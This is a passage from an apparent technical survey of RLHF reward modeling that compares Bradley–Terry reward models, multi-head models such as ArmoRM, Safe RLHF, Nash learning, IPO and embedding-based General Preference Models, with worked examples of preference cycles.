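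In the three-group example the sum is 1.78. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would make the judges almost perfectly consistent and raise each probability to nearly 2/3, bringing the sum close to its limit of 2. A cycle with 0.8 at every step would have a sum of 2.4, so it is impossible for any number of groups, as long as the same mix of people judges all three pairs. If only groups 1 and 3 compared $a$ with $b$, only groups 1 and 2 compared $b$ with $c$, and only groups 2 and 3 compared $c$ with $a$, each probability would be 0.881 and the sum would be 2.64.

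This condition and weak stochastic transitivity don't imply each other, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. All four combinations are possible:

| $P(a \succ b)$ | $P(b \succ c)$ | $P(c \succ a)$ | Sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.155 | 1.56 | holds | possible |
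| 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 1.78 | fails | possible |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 | holds | impossible |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | fails | impossible |

Replacing a single reward with a mixture would not explain people's choices in the third row, because no population of Bradley–Terry judges could have produced those frequencies. A single reward can still rank the responses in the order the majority prefers.

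For up to five responses, a mixture of rankings can produce the observed choice frequencies exactly when every three responses satisfy the triangle condition in both directions. If we picked the three probabilities at random between 0 and 1, they would violate this condition a third of the time and weak stochastic transitivity a quarter of the time. But many different mixtures can produce the same frequencies. For example, we would also get 0.593 at every step if 56% of the population were split equally into three groups with perfectly consistent rankings and the other 44% chose at random.

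## Multi-head reward models

Even a single person judging a response may care about several attributes at once, such as helpfulness, correctness, length and safety. A multi-head reward model scores such attributes separately. It is usually one network with several output layers, or heads, that each produce one score. Developers then have to decide how to use the scores to rank two responses or train a policy.

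### ArmoRM: from 19 scores to one

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that learns from ratings as well as comparisons. Unlike comparisons, ratings record how far apart two responses are.

ArmoRM calculates a reward in three steps. First, 19 heads each score the response on one attribute. The developers froze a Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted the heads by linear regression to ratings from eight datasets. Similar attributes have separate heads if different judges rated them, so one helpfulness head predicts human annotators' ratings and another predicts GPT-4's.

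Second, ArmoRM corrects for length. Most of the scores rise with verbosity, so it subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each. The developers chose the multiples so that the corrected scores no longer correlate with verbosity on a reference dataset.

Third, a small gating network reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight $g_i(x)$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum

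$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big).$$

The gate learns from pairwise comparisons using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on $\beta R$, while the heads stay fixed. Here $\beta$ is a learned scale, not the KL coefficient. It starts at 100, so a difference of 0.02 in $R$ initially gives a preference probability of 0.88.

Suppose the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2 for a mathematics question, and reverses the weights for a question about explosives. On both questions, response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.8. Response A wins on the mathematics question, by 0.78 to 0.56, but loses on the question about explosives, by 0.42 to 0.74.

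ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on. It gained more than ten points on difficult chat and on reasoning, and lost 2.5 on ordinary chat. The heads may not account for all of the improvement, because ArmoRM's training also used about 585,000 rated examples and a million comparisons.

### Why the weighted sum is a repair

ArmoRM uses the same weights for two responses to the same prompt, so it gives each response a single score $R(x,y)$ that doesn't depend on the other response. With $r(x,y) = \beta R(x,y)$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. All three of the Bradley–Terry model's claims can hold, and like a model with one head, ArmoRM can't represent a cycle of preferences. This is true even though the weights change from prompt to prompt, because the Bradley–Terry model compares only responses to the same prompt.

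Each response would still have one number if the weights depended on the response being scored, or if a developer multiplied the scores together or took the lowest one. The scalar claim could fail only if the weights depend on both responses in a comparison.

Using several heads seems to change how the network computes rewards. *reward-lens* (2026) identifies the layer at which the reward difference between two responses reaches half its final size. In a reward model with a single head, this happens about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM it happens earlier on average, and the point varies much more from pair to pair. But the Bradley–Terry model doesn't restrict how a network computes rewards, because it only describes how rewards lead to choices.

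### Ratings and comparisons on the same responses

ArmoRM's heads learn from ratings and its gate from comparisons, which raises the question of which data work better. A different team, Wang and colleagues, tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on five attributes, and also said which response they preferred and by how much. The team could therefore train both kinds of reward model on the same responses, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model:

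| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley–Terry with ordinary loss | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley–Terry with scaled loss | 93.7 |

Scores near 93 on this benchmark have a standard error of about half a point, so neither kind of data is clearly better. Adding four more heads did not improve on the helpfulness head alone. The best results came from combining the two kinds of training. Multiplying the second stage's change to the network's parameters by 1.52 raised the score to 94.1.

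Ratings and comparisons overlap a good deal, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons capture differences that a five-point scale misses. Ratings also provide a zero point, which comparisons can't determine. A regression score of 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, whereas the best Bradley–Terry model's rewards have no fixed scale and ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

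Regression only minimises the squared error between predicted and actual ratings, so it has no link function. Ranking responses by a regression score relies on the scalar claim but not on the other two. The combined model relies on all three claims because it ends with a single head and a Bradley–Terry loss.

### Training both kinds of head together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train both kinds of head at once on one shared network. Let $r_0$ be the reward from a Bradley–Terry head, $r_1,\dots,r_k$ the attribute scores, and $s_i$ the annotators' ratings. The loss is

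$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_0(x,y_w)-r_0(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-s_i\big)^2\Big].$$

The comparisons and the ratings can come from different datasets, which is convenient because detailed ratings are scarcer.

The attribute heads gained the most. Joint training of a 7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 rated responses raised their average score from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench, compared with training on the ratings alone. In a smaller model, the Bradley–Terry head's score rose from 64.2 to 71.0 on RewardBench. Some of the gain may come from joint training using more data than either separate method.

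With a gate like ArmoRM's, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0, against 88.8 for a model ten times its size that had learned from the same ratings. An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM at 90.4, with far fewer rated examples. (ArmoRM's earlier figure of 89.0 includes an extra category of test pairs.)

Joint training also helped against over-optimisation. When the policy's prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data, the policy's scores from a larger "gold" reward model kept improving during training. Training the two kinds of reward model separately and adding their scores was less reliable. In best-of-$n$ sampling, it did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone because the attribute scores were poor.

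Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the Bradley–Terry head does well by itself. Under certain assumptions, including that the two kinds of data broadly agree about quality, there are constants $c \ge 0$ and $\varepsilon \ge 0$ such that

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y) \;\ge\; c\,r_0(x,y) - \varepsilon.$$

If $c$ is positive, a high enough reward guarantees a reasonable average over the attributes. But a response with a good average can still be unsafe, and of two responses, the one with the higher reward may not have the higher average.

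Joint training is a repair for the same reason that a margin term is. The ratings affect how the network learns, and a developer can delete the attribute heads after training and use $r_0$ as an ordinary reward.

### Comparing one attribute at a time

All these methods score each response before comparing it with another. Tversky described the opposite order in 1969, in the theoretical part of the paper on gambles. In the additive-difference model, a person compares two options on each attribute, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and then adds these up. For responses, $y$ is preferable to $y'$ if

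$$\sum_i \varphi_i\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y')\big) > 0.$$

Each $\varphi_i$ is a continuous increasing function, and reversing the sign of a difference reverses the sign of the output. If every $\varphi_i$ just multiplies the difference by a constant, the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, because subtracting weighted sums equals adding weighted differences. Otherwise, the order can change the result a great deal.

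Let three answers have these scores for accuracy, clarity and warmth:

$$a = (2,1,0), \qquad b = (1,0,2), \qquad c = (0,2,1).$$

Adding the scores gives each answer 3, a three-way tie. Comparing the answers in pairs by the number of attributes on which each wins gives a cycle instead. Answer $a$ beats $b$ on accuracy and clarity, $b$ beats $c$ on accuracy and warmth, and $c$ beats $a$ on clarity and warmth, each by two attributes to one.

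Counting makes $\varphi$ a step function, which is a limiting case of Tversky's model, but continuous functions produce cycles too. To get probabilities, Tversky applies an increasing function to the total. With the logistic function, and the same $\varphi$ for every attribute, the results are:

| What each difference contributes, with its sign | Total for $a$ against $b$ | $P(a \succ b)$ | Result |
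|---|---|---|---|
| The difference itself | 0 | 0.50 | three-way tie |
| Its square root | 0.59 | 0.64 | $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, $c$ beats $a$ |
| 1 for any difference | 1 | 0.73 | the same cycle |
| Its square | −2 | 0.12 | the opposite cycle |

The other two comparisons in each cycle have the same probabilities. In the last two rows, the three winning probabilities add up to 2.19 and 2.64. For any fixed mixture of Bradley–Terry judges, this sum is at most 2, so one person who compares attributes separately can produce cycles that disagreement between people can't explain.

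Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, the model avoids cycles everywhere only if every $\varphi_i$ is linear. In that case, the scores add up to one reward and the difference claim holds as well. There is no version with three attributes in which the scalar claim is always true but the difference claim fails. (A particular set of responses may still happen to contain no cycle.)

With two attributes, the functions only have to be the same up to a change of unit, so a single number can rank the answers even where the difference claim fails. For example, if both functions are square roots, answers with scores of (1,1) and (2,0) tie, but the first beats an answer with scores of (0,0) 88% of the time and the second beats it 80% of the time. The difference claim requires tied answers to do equally well against any third.

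Tversky thought that the way options are presented would affect how people compare them. Voters are more likely to form an overall impression of each political candidate if the candidates speak one after another, and to compare them issue by issue if they debate one issue at a time. Annotators may do the same, so a form that asks for a comparison on each attribute could encourage cycles in their overall choices. Ranyard and colleagues fitted a simplified additive-difference model to choices from Tversky's gamble experiment and four replications. For about a fifth of participants, a version that allows intransitive choices fitted significantly better than a model in which people ignore small differences.

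ArmoRM is a repair because it combines each response's head scores into one number before comparing responses, which preserves the core. A non-linear additive-difference model compares responses head by head and only then combines the results into one number. That number belongs to a pair of responses, so even the scalar claim can fail. This model is therefore a rejection, even if it has the same heads as ArmoRM and they give every response the same scores.

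### A limit on harm instead of a fixed weight

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combines separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness during policy training, with a weight that changes as training goes on. A detailed answer to someone who asks how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe, so annotators compare the two responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also label each response as safe or unsafe.

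A Bradley–Terry reward model $r$ learns from the first set of comparisons. A second Bradley–Terry model, the cost model $c$, learns from the second set to give the more harmful response a higher cost. Its loss also includes the safety labels, treating each as a comparison with an imaginary zero-cost response on the boundary between safe and unsafe. A positive cost therefore means "unsafe", which comparisons between real responses alone couldn't establish.

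Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately raised their agreement with one another from 61.7% for a single overall preference to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. One would expect this if people weigh the two attributes differently.

Dai and colleagues would ideally maximise reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. That is hard to train, so they limit the average cost instead:

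$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. In practice, training maximises $r - \lambda c$. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it has room to spare.

Suppose one response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first scores 2.5 and the second 1.5. With $\lambda = 2$, the first scores 1 and the second 3. Each response has a single score for a given $\lambda$, but their order can change as $\lambda$ changes during training, even if the responses and people's opinions of them stay the same.

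*Safe RLHF* is therefore an intermediate case. It keeps the Bradley–Terry model for each attribute but no longer has one fixed reward for overall preference. If training could reach every possible policy, $\lambda$ would settle at some value $\lambda^*$, and the final policy would be the best one for the fixed reward $r - \lambda^* c$ with the usual KL penalty. But $r - \lambda^* c$ is not a hypothesis about which response people prefer, because $\lambda^*$ depends on the mix of prompts and on the reference policy. Adding many harmless prompts could lower $\lambda^*$ and reverse the ranking of two responses to an unrelated question.

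After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less favored one attribute and harmed the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the weight adjusted during training. A fixed weight between those values might have done better, or adjusting the weight may help training.

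The stricter goal that Dai and colleagues gave up would have been easier to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model. A rule that ranks every safe response above every unsafe one, then ranks safe responses by helpfulness and unsafe ones by cost, never produces a cycle, so the scalar claim holds. But the difference claim may fail, because people might choose a safe response over an unsafe one 99% of the time however helpful the safe one is. Two safe responses with different rewards would then have the same chance of beating the same unsafe response, whereas Bradley–Terry gives the one with the higher reward a better chance.

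A policy can also meet a limit on average cost while occasionally causing serious harm. If 90% of its responses have a cost of −1 and the other 10% have a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies the limit when $d = 0$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps two Bradley–Terry models but requires a high-confidence guarantee that the policy meets the safety limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the cost model with one trained on labelled responses, because comparisons force a model to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier as the cost model and found that it reduced harm much less effectively.

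### Postponing the sum, or never taking it

Developers can also let users choose the weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies a single language model that takes the weights as an input, so one user can ask for more safety and another for more detail. Without this input, each set of weights could need its own training run. Once a user has chosen the weights, $\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$ is an ordinary reward, so this approach still repairs the Bradley–Terry model and drops only the assumption that one reward suits every user.

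Other methods keep the attributes separate. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) uses pairwise preferences for each criterion and looks for a Blackwell winner, the policy with the best worst-case result across all opposing policies and criteria. This policy may have to choose among responses at random.

Suppose that, for the same three answers, the higher score always wins on each attribute. A policy that always gives $a$ loses every comparison with $c$ on clarity. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time does better, but against $a$ it wins only one sixth of the time on accuracy, counting a tie as half a win. No policy can guarantee more than that. If we count attributes won instead, the same mixed policy wins half the time against any opponent. Keeping the attributes separate avoids choosing weights, but it can leave every policy with a low win rate on some attribute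 against some opponent.

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models and addresses this problem by penalising opponents that stray far from the reference policy. A language model judges each pair of responses on a checklist written for the prompt, and training concentrates on the item where the current policy does worst. Splitting the overall verdict into separate items made the judge's preferences less cyclic, but some cycles remained within single items. The method does not assume that one number can order the responses, even on one attribute, so it rejects the scalar claim. With models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, it outperformed the alternatives the researchers tried, including ones that combine the items into a single score.

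Many recent reward models write a critique of two responses and then name the better one, without producing attribute scores. Any weighing of attributes therefore takes place separately for each pair. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, find that even in leading models, 20–30% of correct verdicts come with a flawed critique. The attributes a critique mentions may therefore not be the ones that determined the verdict.

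## Preference functions without a reward

A model that takes two responses together and predicts which is better computes a preference function, $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$. The two probabilities for a pair must add up to one, but the probabilities for different pairs don't constrain each other. For example, $P(a \succ b \mid x)$ and $P(b \succ c \mid x)$ can both be 0.7 while $P(c \succ a \mid x)$ is 0.6.

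In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference function by prompting a language model to choose the better of two summaries and fine-tuning it on human choices. With enough data, the best prediction for each pair is the true frequency with which people prefer one summary to the other, regardless of how often the developer collected that pair. When the Bradley–Terry model is false, a fitted reward does depend on how often each pair was collected, as the reversed ranking in the earlier cyclic example showed. Munos and colleagues therefore expect a preference function to need less relearning as the policy changes, though with limited data it will still be less accurate on rare pairs.

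The extra freedom requires more computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that the number of runs needed to fully compare $K$ responses grows with $K^2$. A reward model can score 64 responses in 64 runs, but comparing every pair takes 2,016 runs, or 4,032 if the developer checks both orders. Checking both is sensible because position bias persists even after training on shuffled pairs.

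Without a reward, it is also unclear what the policy should maximise.

### A game between policies

Munos and colleagues look for the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats a response from $\pi'$. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the game has a solution in which both sides use the same policy and win half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner, and credits Wang, Liu and Jin with first considering this kind of learning, earlier in 2023.

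The cycle above has a simple solution. Let the policy give $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$. The winner's advantage over an even chance is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 in the three pairs. If none of the three responses can beat the policy, then

$$0.2\,p_b - 0.1\,p_c = 0, \qquad 0.2\,p_c - 0.2\,p_a = 0, \qquad 0.1\,p_a - 0.2\,p_b = 0.$$

The solution is to answer $a$ 40% of the time, $b$ 20% and $c$ 40%. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives $a$ the highest reward, so a policy that maximises reward without a penalty always answers $a$ and loses to $c$ 60% of the time.

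Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium treats a divided population better. In their example, three types of people each have one strong preference and are otherwise indifferent, and their combined preferences form a cycle. Maximising the fitted reward always produces $y_1$ if the first type makes up slightly less than a third of the population, and always $y_2$ if it makes up slightly more. The equilibrium stays close to an equal mixture of all three responses in both cases.

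That contrast holds only without the KL penalty. With the penalty, nearly equal rewards keep the policy close to the reference, so the policy doesn't jump either. The equilibrium can also jump. In the earlier cycle, if the chance of $a$ beating $c$ rises from just under 50% to just over it, the equilibrium goes from an even mixture of $a$ and $c$ to always answering $a$.

### When the game and the reward agree

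If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the response with the highest reward beats every other response at least half the time. A policy that always gives this response therefore wins at least half the time against any opponent. No policy can guarantee more, because any policy wins exactly half the time against itself. Always giving the highest-reward response is thus a solution of the game, and the only one if no other response has an equal reward.

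This argument needs only one response that no majority rejects in favour of another, which the scalar claim guarantees. It doesn't use the logistic function or the difference between rewards, and it holds even if there are cycles further down the ranking. Using the game instead of a reward changes the unpenalised optimum only if a cycle includes the top of the ranking or the fitted reward puts the wrong response first.

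The agreement can break down once something restricts the policy. Munos and colleagues give three responses Bradley–Terry rewards of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, so $y_2$ is best in both senses. Then they allow only policies that produce $y_1$ exactly twice as often as $y_2$. The highest average reward now comes from giving $y_1$ two thirds of the time and $y_2$ one third. But a policy that always gives $y_3$ beats that mixture in 50.5% of comparisons:

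$$\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac{2}{11} \approx 0.505.$$

The high reward of $y_2$ greatly raises the mixture's average reward, but each comparison counts as at most one win, however large the difference in reward. Shared parameters and the KL penalty also restrict a real policy, so Nash learning and ordinary RLHF can produce different policies even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

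### Finding the equilibrium

Two copies of a policy that train against each other may circle round the equilibrium without settling. Averaging all the past policies solves this in theory, but storing many copies of a language model is expensive. Nash-MD, the algorithm Munos and colleagues propose, has the policy play against a blend of itself and the reference policy instead:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

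Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, which now applies to both players. Each update makes a response more likely if it often beats the blend. Munos and colleagues prove that, if the step size decreases, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, and that its KL distance from that equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. The proof assumes that the policy can set the probability of every response separately, which a language model can't do.

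Munos and colleagues tested several versions of their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The version whose opponent was mostly the current policy, with a weight of 0.125 on the starting policy, beat an ordinary RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Pure self-play beat the RLHF model 48.9% of the time. A policy trained only against the fixed starting policy beat that policy 94.3% of the time but beat the RLHF model only 14.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues don't present these results as proof that the game is better than a reward, because the two approaches used different learned judges and they did not tune the settings.

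Later methods mostly simplify the training. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) samples several responses to each prompt and estimates how often each one beats the current policy. It then updates the policy by regression on the change in each response's log-probability. The target is $0.2\eta$ for a response that wins 70% of the time and zero for one that wins half the time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven other methods in the same line of work, including one for games with more than two players.

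Nash learning drops all three claims of the Bradley–Terry model. It keeps forced choice, the assumption that the prompt contains the relevant context, and a form of pooling, since $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$. It therefore treats a cycle that comes from disagreement between groups as just as valid a target as a cycle within one person's choices. The method still trains on a number for each response, $P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)$, but that number changes whenever the opponent $\tilde\pi_t$ changes.

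### IPO and the return of a single score

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps the opponent fixed. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive it from a general objective,

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

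where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the training responses and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If $\Psi$ turns probabilities into log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the first term is the average of $r(y) - r(y')$. The opponent's part is a constant, so this is the usual RLHF objective.

Azar and colleagues object to the log-odds because they have no upper limit. If $y$ always beats $y'$, the reward difference is infinite, and the best policy never produces $y'$, however strong the KL penalty is. With few votes, $y$ can easily win every time by chance. If its true preference rate is 80%, three people will all choose it about half the time, and a single vote is always unanimous. Ordinary RLHF suffers less from this in practice because the reward network stops short of infinite rewards, whereas DPO has no separate reward network to limit the rewards.

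IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, so $\Psi(q) = q$. The first term becomes the average of

$$u_\mu(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

the rate at which $y$ beats the fixed opponent, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{u_\mu(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This is the formula for the best RLHF policy with $u_\mu$ in place of the reward. Azar and colleagues note that one could optimise their objective by ordinary RLHF with the win rate as the reward, and *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes IPO in that form.

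The win rate is a single number for each response, but it depends on the opponent. In the cyclic example, three opponents produce three different winners:

| Opponent's mix of $a$, $b$, $c$ | $u_\mu(a)$ | $u_\mu(b)$ | $u_\mu(c)$ | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.533 | 0.500 | 0.467 | $a$ |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.56 | $c$ |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.49 | $b$ |

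If the difference claim is true, a response with a higher reward does better against every opponent, so the order of the responses doesn't depend on $\mu$, although their spacing does. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the explicit formula for the optimum to separate the influence of the sampling policy from that of the reference policy.

### How IPO learns from votes

Nobody observes $u_\mu$ directly, so Azar and colleagues need a loss that uses only recorded votes. Let $g(y) = \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$. For the best policy,

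$$g(y) - g(y') = \frac{u_\mu(y) - u_\mu(y')}{\beta}.$$

One could train the policy by minimising the squared gap between the two sides. The trick is to replace $u_\mu(y) - u_\mu(y')$ with the vote $I$, which is 1 if $y$ wins and 0 if it loses. For a single pair this is a poor substitute, but on average it makes no difference to the best policy. After expanding the square, only one term involves both the policy and the votes. If $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $\mu$, that term is

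$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(y) - g(y'))\,I\big] = \mathbb{E}[g\,u_\mu] - \mathbb{E}\big[g\,(1-u_\mu)\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[g\,u_\mu] - \mathbb{E}[g].$$

The term with the true win rates is $2\,\mathbb{E}[g\,u_\mu] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[u_\mu]$. A policy beats itself half the time, so $\mathbb{E}[u_\mu] = \tfrac12$ and the two terms are equal. The proof depends on both responses coming from the same policy, so it doesn't cover datasets in which a strong model wrote the preferred responses and a weak model wrote the rejected ones.

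Using each pair in both orders gives the loss that developers minimise:

$$\Big(g(y_w) - g(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the loss on a single vote is lowest when the policy multiplies the winner's odds by about 148. If 70% of people choose $a$ over $b$ and these are the only responses, the targets of 5 and −5 average to 2. With the same $\beta$, DPO's target would be 8.47, or infinity if the vote were unanimous.

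*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes a drawback of a finite target. If the reference policy favours the losing response strongly enough, the trained policy can reach zero loss and still favour that response. With a target of 5 and a reference policy that makes the loser 1,000 times as likely as the winner, a policy with zero loss still makes the loser nearly seven times as likely.

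*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, calls IPO "preference model free" because its derivation doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model. That is true of the derivation, but the loss also has a second reading, as a least-squares fit of

$$P(y \succ y') \approx \tfrac12 + u_\mu(y) - u_\mu(y').$$

IPO uses a difference of two scores with a linear link function. When the three responses in the cycle have equal shares, it gives 0.533 for $a$ over $b$, 0.533 for $b$ over $c$ and 0.567 for $a$ over $c$. These values match the best Bradley–Terry fit to two decimal places, so IPO also fails to represent the cycle.

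So IPO gives up the logistic claim and doesn't need the other two to be true of people. What it keeps is a policy that maximises one number per response. It parts with that too if the developer updates the opponent during training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) studies such an online version, and Munos and colleagues describe it as approximating the Nash equilibrium by self-play. At the equilibrium of the penalised game, the policy satisfies IPO's formula with itself as the opponent:

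$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*)}{\beta}\Big).$$

A fixed reward, $P(y \succ \pi^*)$, would therefore lead to the same policy, but nobody can calculate it without first solving the game.

### The General Preference Model

Zhang, Zhang and their colleagues (a different team from the one that trained two kinds of head together) wanted a model that can express cycles but needs only one run per response. Their General Preference Model gives each response a vector of $2k$ numbers, called an embedding, instead of a reward. For $k = 1$, with vectors $(p, q)$ and $(p', q')$, the score of the pair is

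$$s(y,y') = p\,q' - q\,p', \qquad P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(s(y,y')\big).$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities add up to one. For larger $k$, the model sums $k$ such terms.

Cycles are possible because the score depends on the angle between two vectors. If both have length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Place $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 0°, 120° and 240°. The angles from $a$ to $b$, from $b$ to $c$ and from $c$ to $a$ are then all 120°, so $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each with probability $\sigma(0.866) \approx 0.70$. The three probabilities add up to 2.11, which is above the limit of 2 for any fixed mixture of Bradley–Terry judges.

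The model reduces to Bradley–Terry if every vector has the form $(r(y), 1)$, because the score is then $r(y) - r(y')$. All the responses lie on a straight line that doesn't pass through the origin, so the preferences can't form a cycle. The model's definition allows this special case, but Zhang and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1 in the version they train, which rules out such vectors unless all the rewards are zero. The trained version can still approximate Bradley–Terry as closely as one likes, because it multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the prompt. With small angles and a large factor, the sine is nearly proportional to the angle, and the angle can serve as a reward.

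How restrictive the model is depends on $k$. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough dimensions it can reproduce any table of scores, in which case it is no more restrictive than the free pair score $s(x,y,y')$. If $k$ is fixed and there are many responses, the model cannot reproduce some tables.

The model drops all three claims. It keeps the logistic function, which imposes no restrictions by itself, and still processes each response separately before comparing it with another.

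### What the experiments with embeddings found

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. With a base model of 2 billion parameters, the average score rose from 74.9 for Bradley–Terry to 82.3 for the best embedding size. With 8 billion parameters, it rose only from 90.6 to 91.9.

Zhang and colleagues also built four datasets of cyclic preferences from existing ratings. In one, the first comparison favored the response that followed instructions better, the second favored the more honest response, and the third favored the more helpful one. The General Preference Model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. A ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so three of the four Bradley–Terry models were close to the best possible score of 67%, although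 Zhang and colleagues liken their results to random guessing. The experiment confirms that embeddings can represent cycles deliberately put in the data, but it doesn't measure how common cycles are in people's choices.

In the last experiment, the General Preference Model and Bradley–Terry were each used to train an 8-billion-parameter language model, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with its own answers. The General Preference Model led in all 12 raw comparisons, but training with it also produced longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969. After an adjustment for length, Bradley–Terry led in 10 of the 12, so most of the General Preference Model's apparent advantage seems to have come from longer answers.

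The training method in these experiments may also have discarded some of the information in the embeddings. It averages each response's scores against samples from the current policy, which gives one number per response in each round. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead calculates a separate advantage for each dimension and samples new responses at every step. It also monitors the policy for drift and adjusts the weights of the dimensions to limit reward hacking.

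### Adding a cyclic part to a reward

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which Huang and colleagues published in May 2026, has both a reward and an embedding:

$$s(y,y') = \underbrace{r(y) - r(y')}_{\text{scalar part}} + \underbrace{v(y)^{\top} W\, v(y')}_{\text{cyclic part}}.$$

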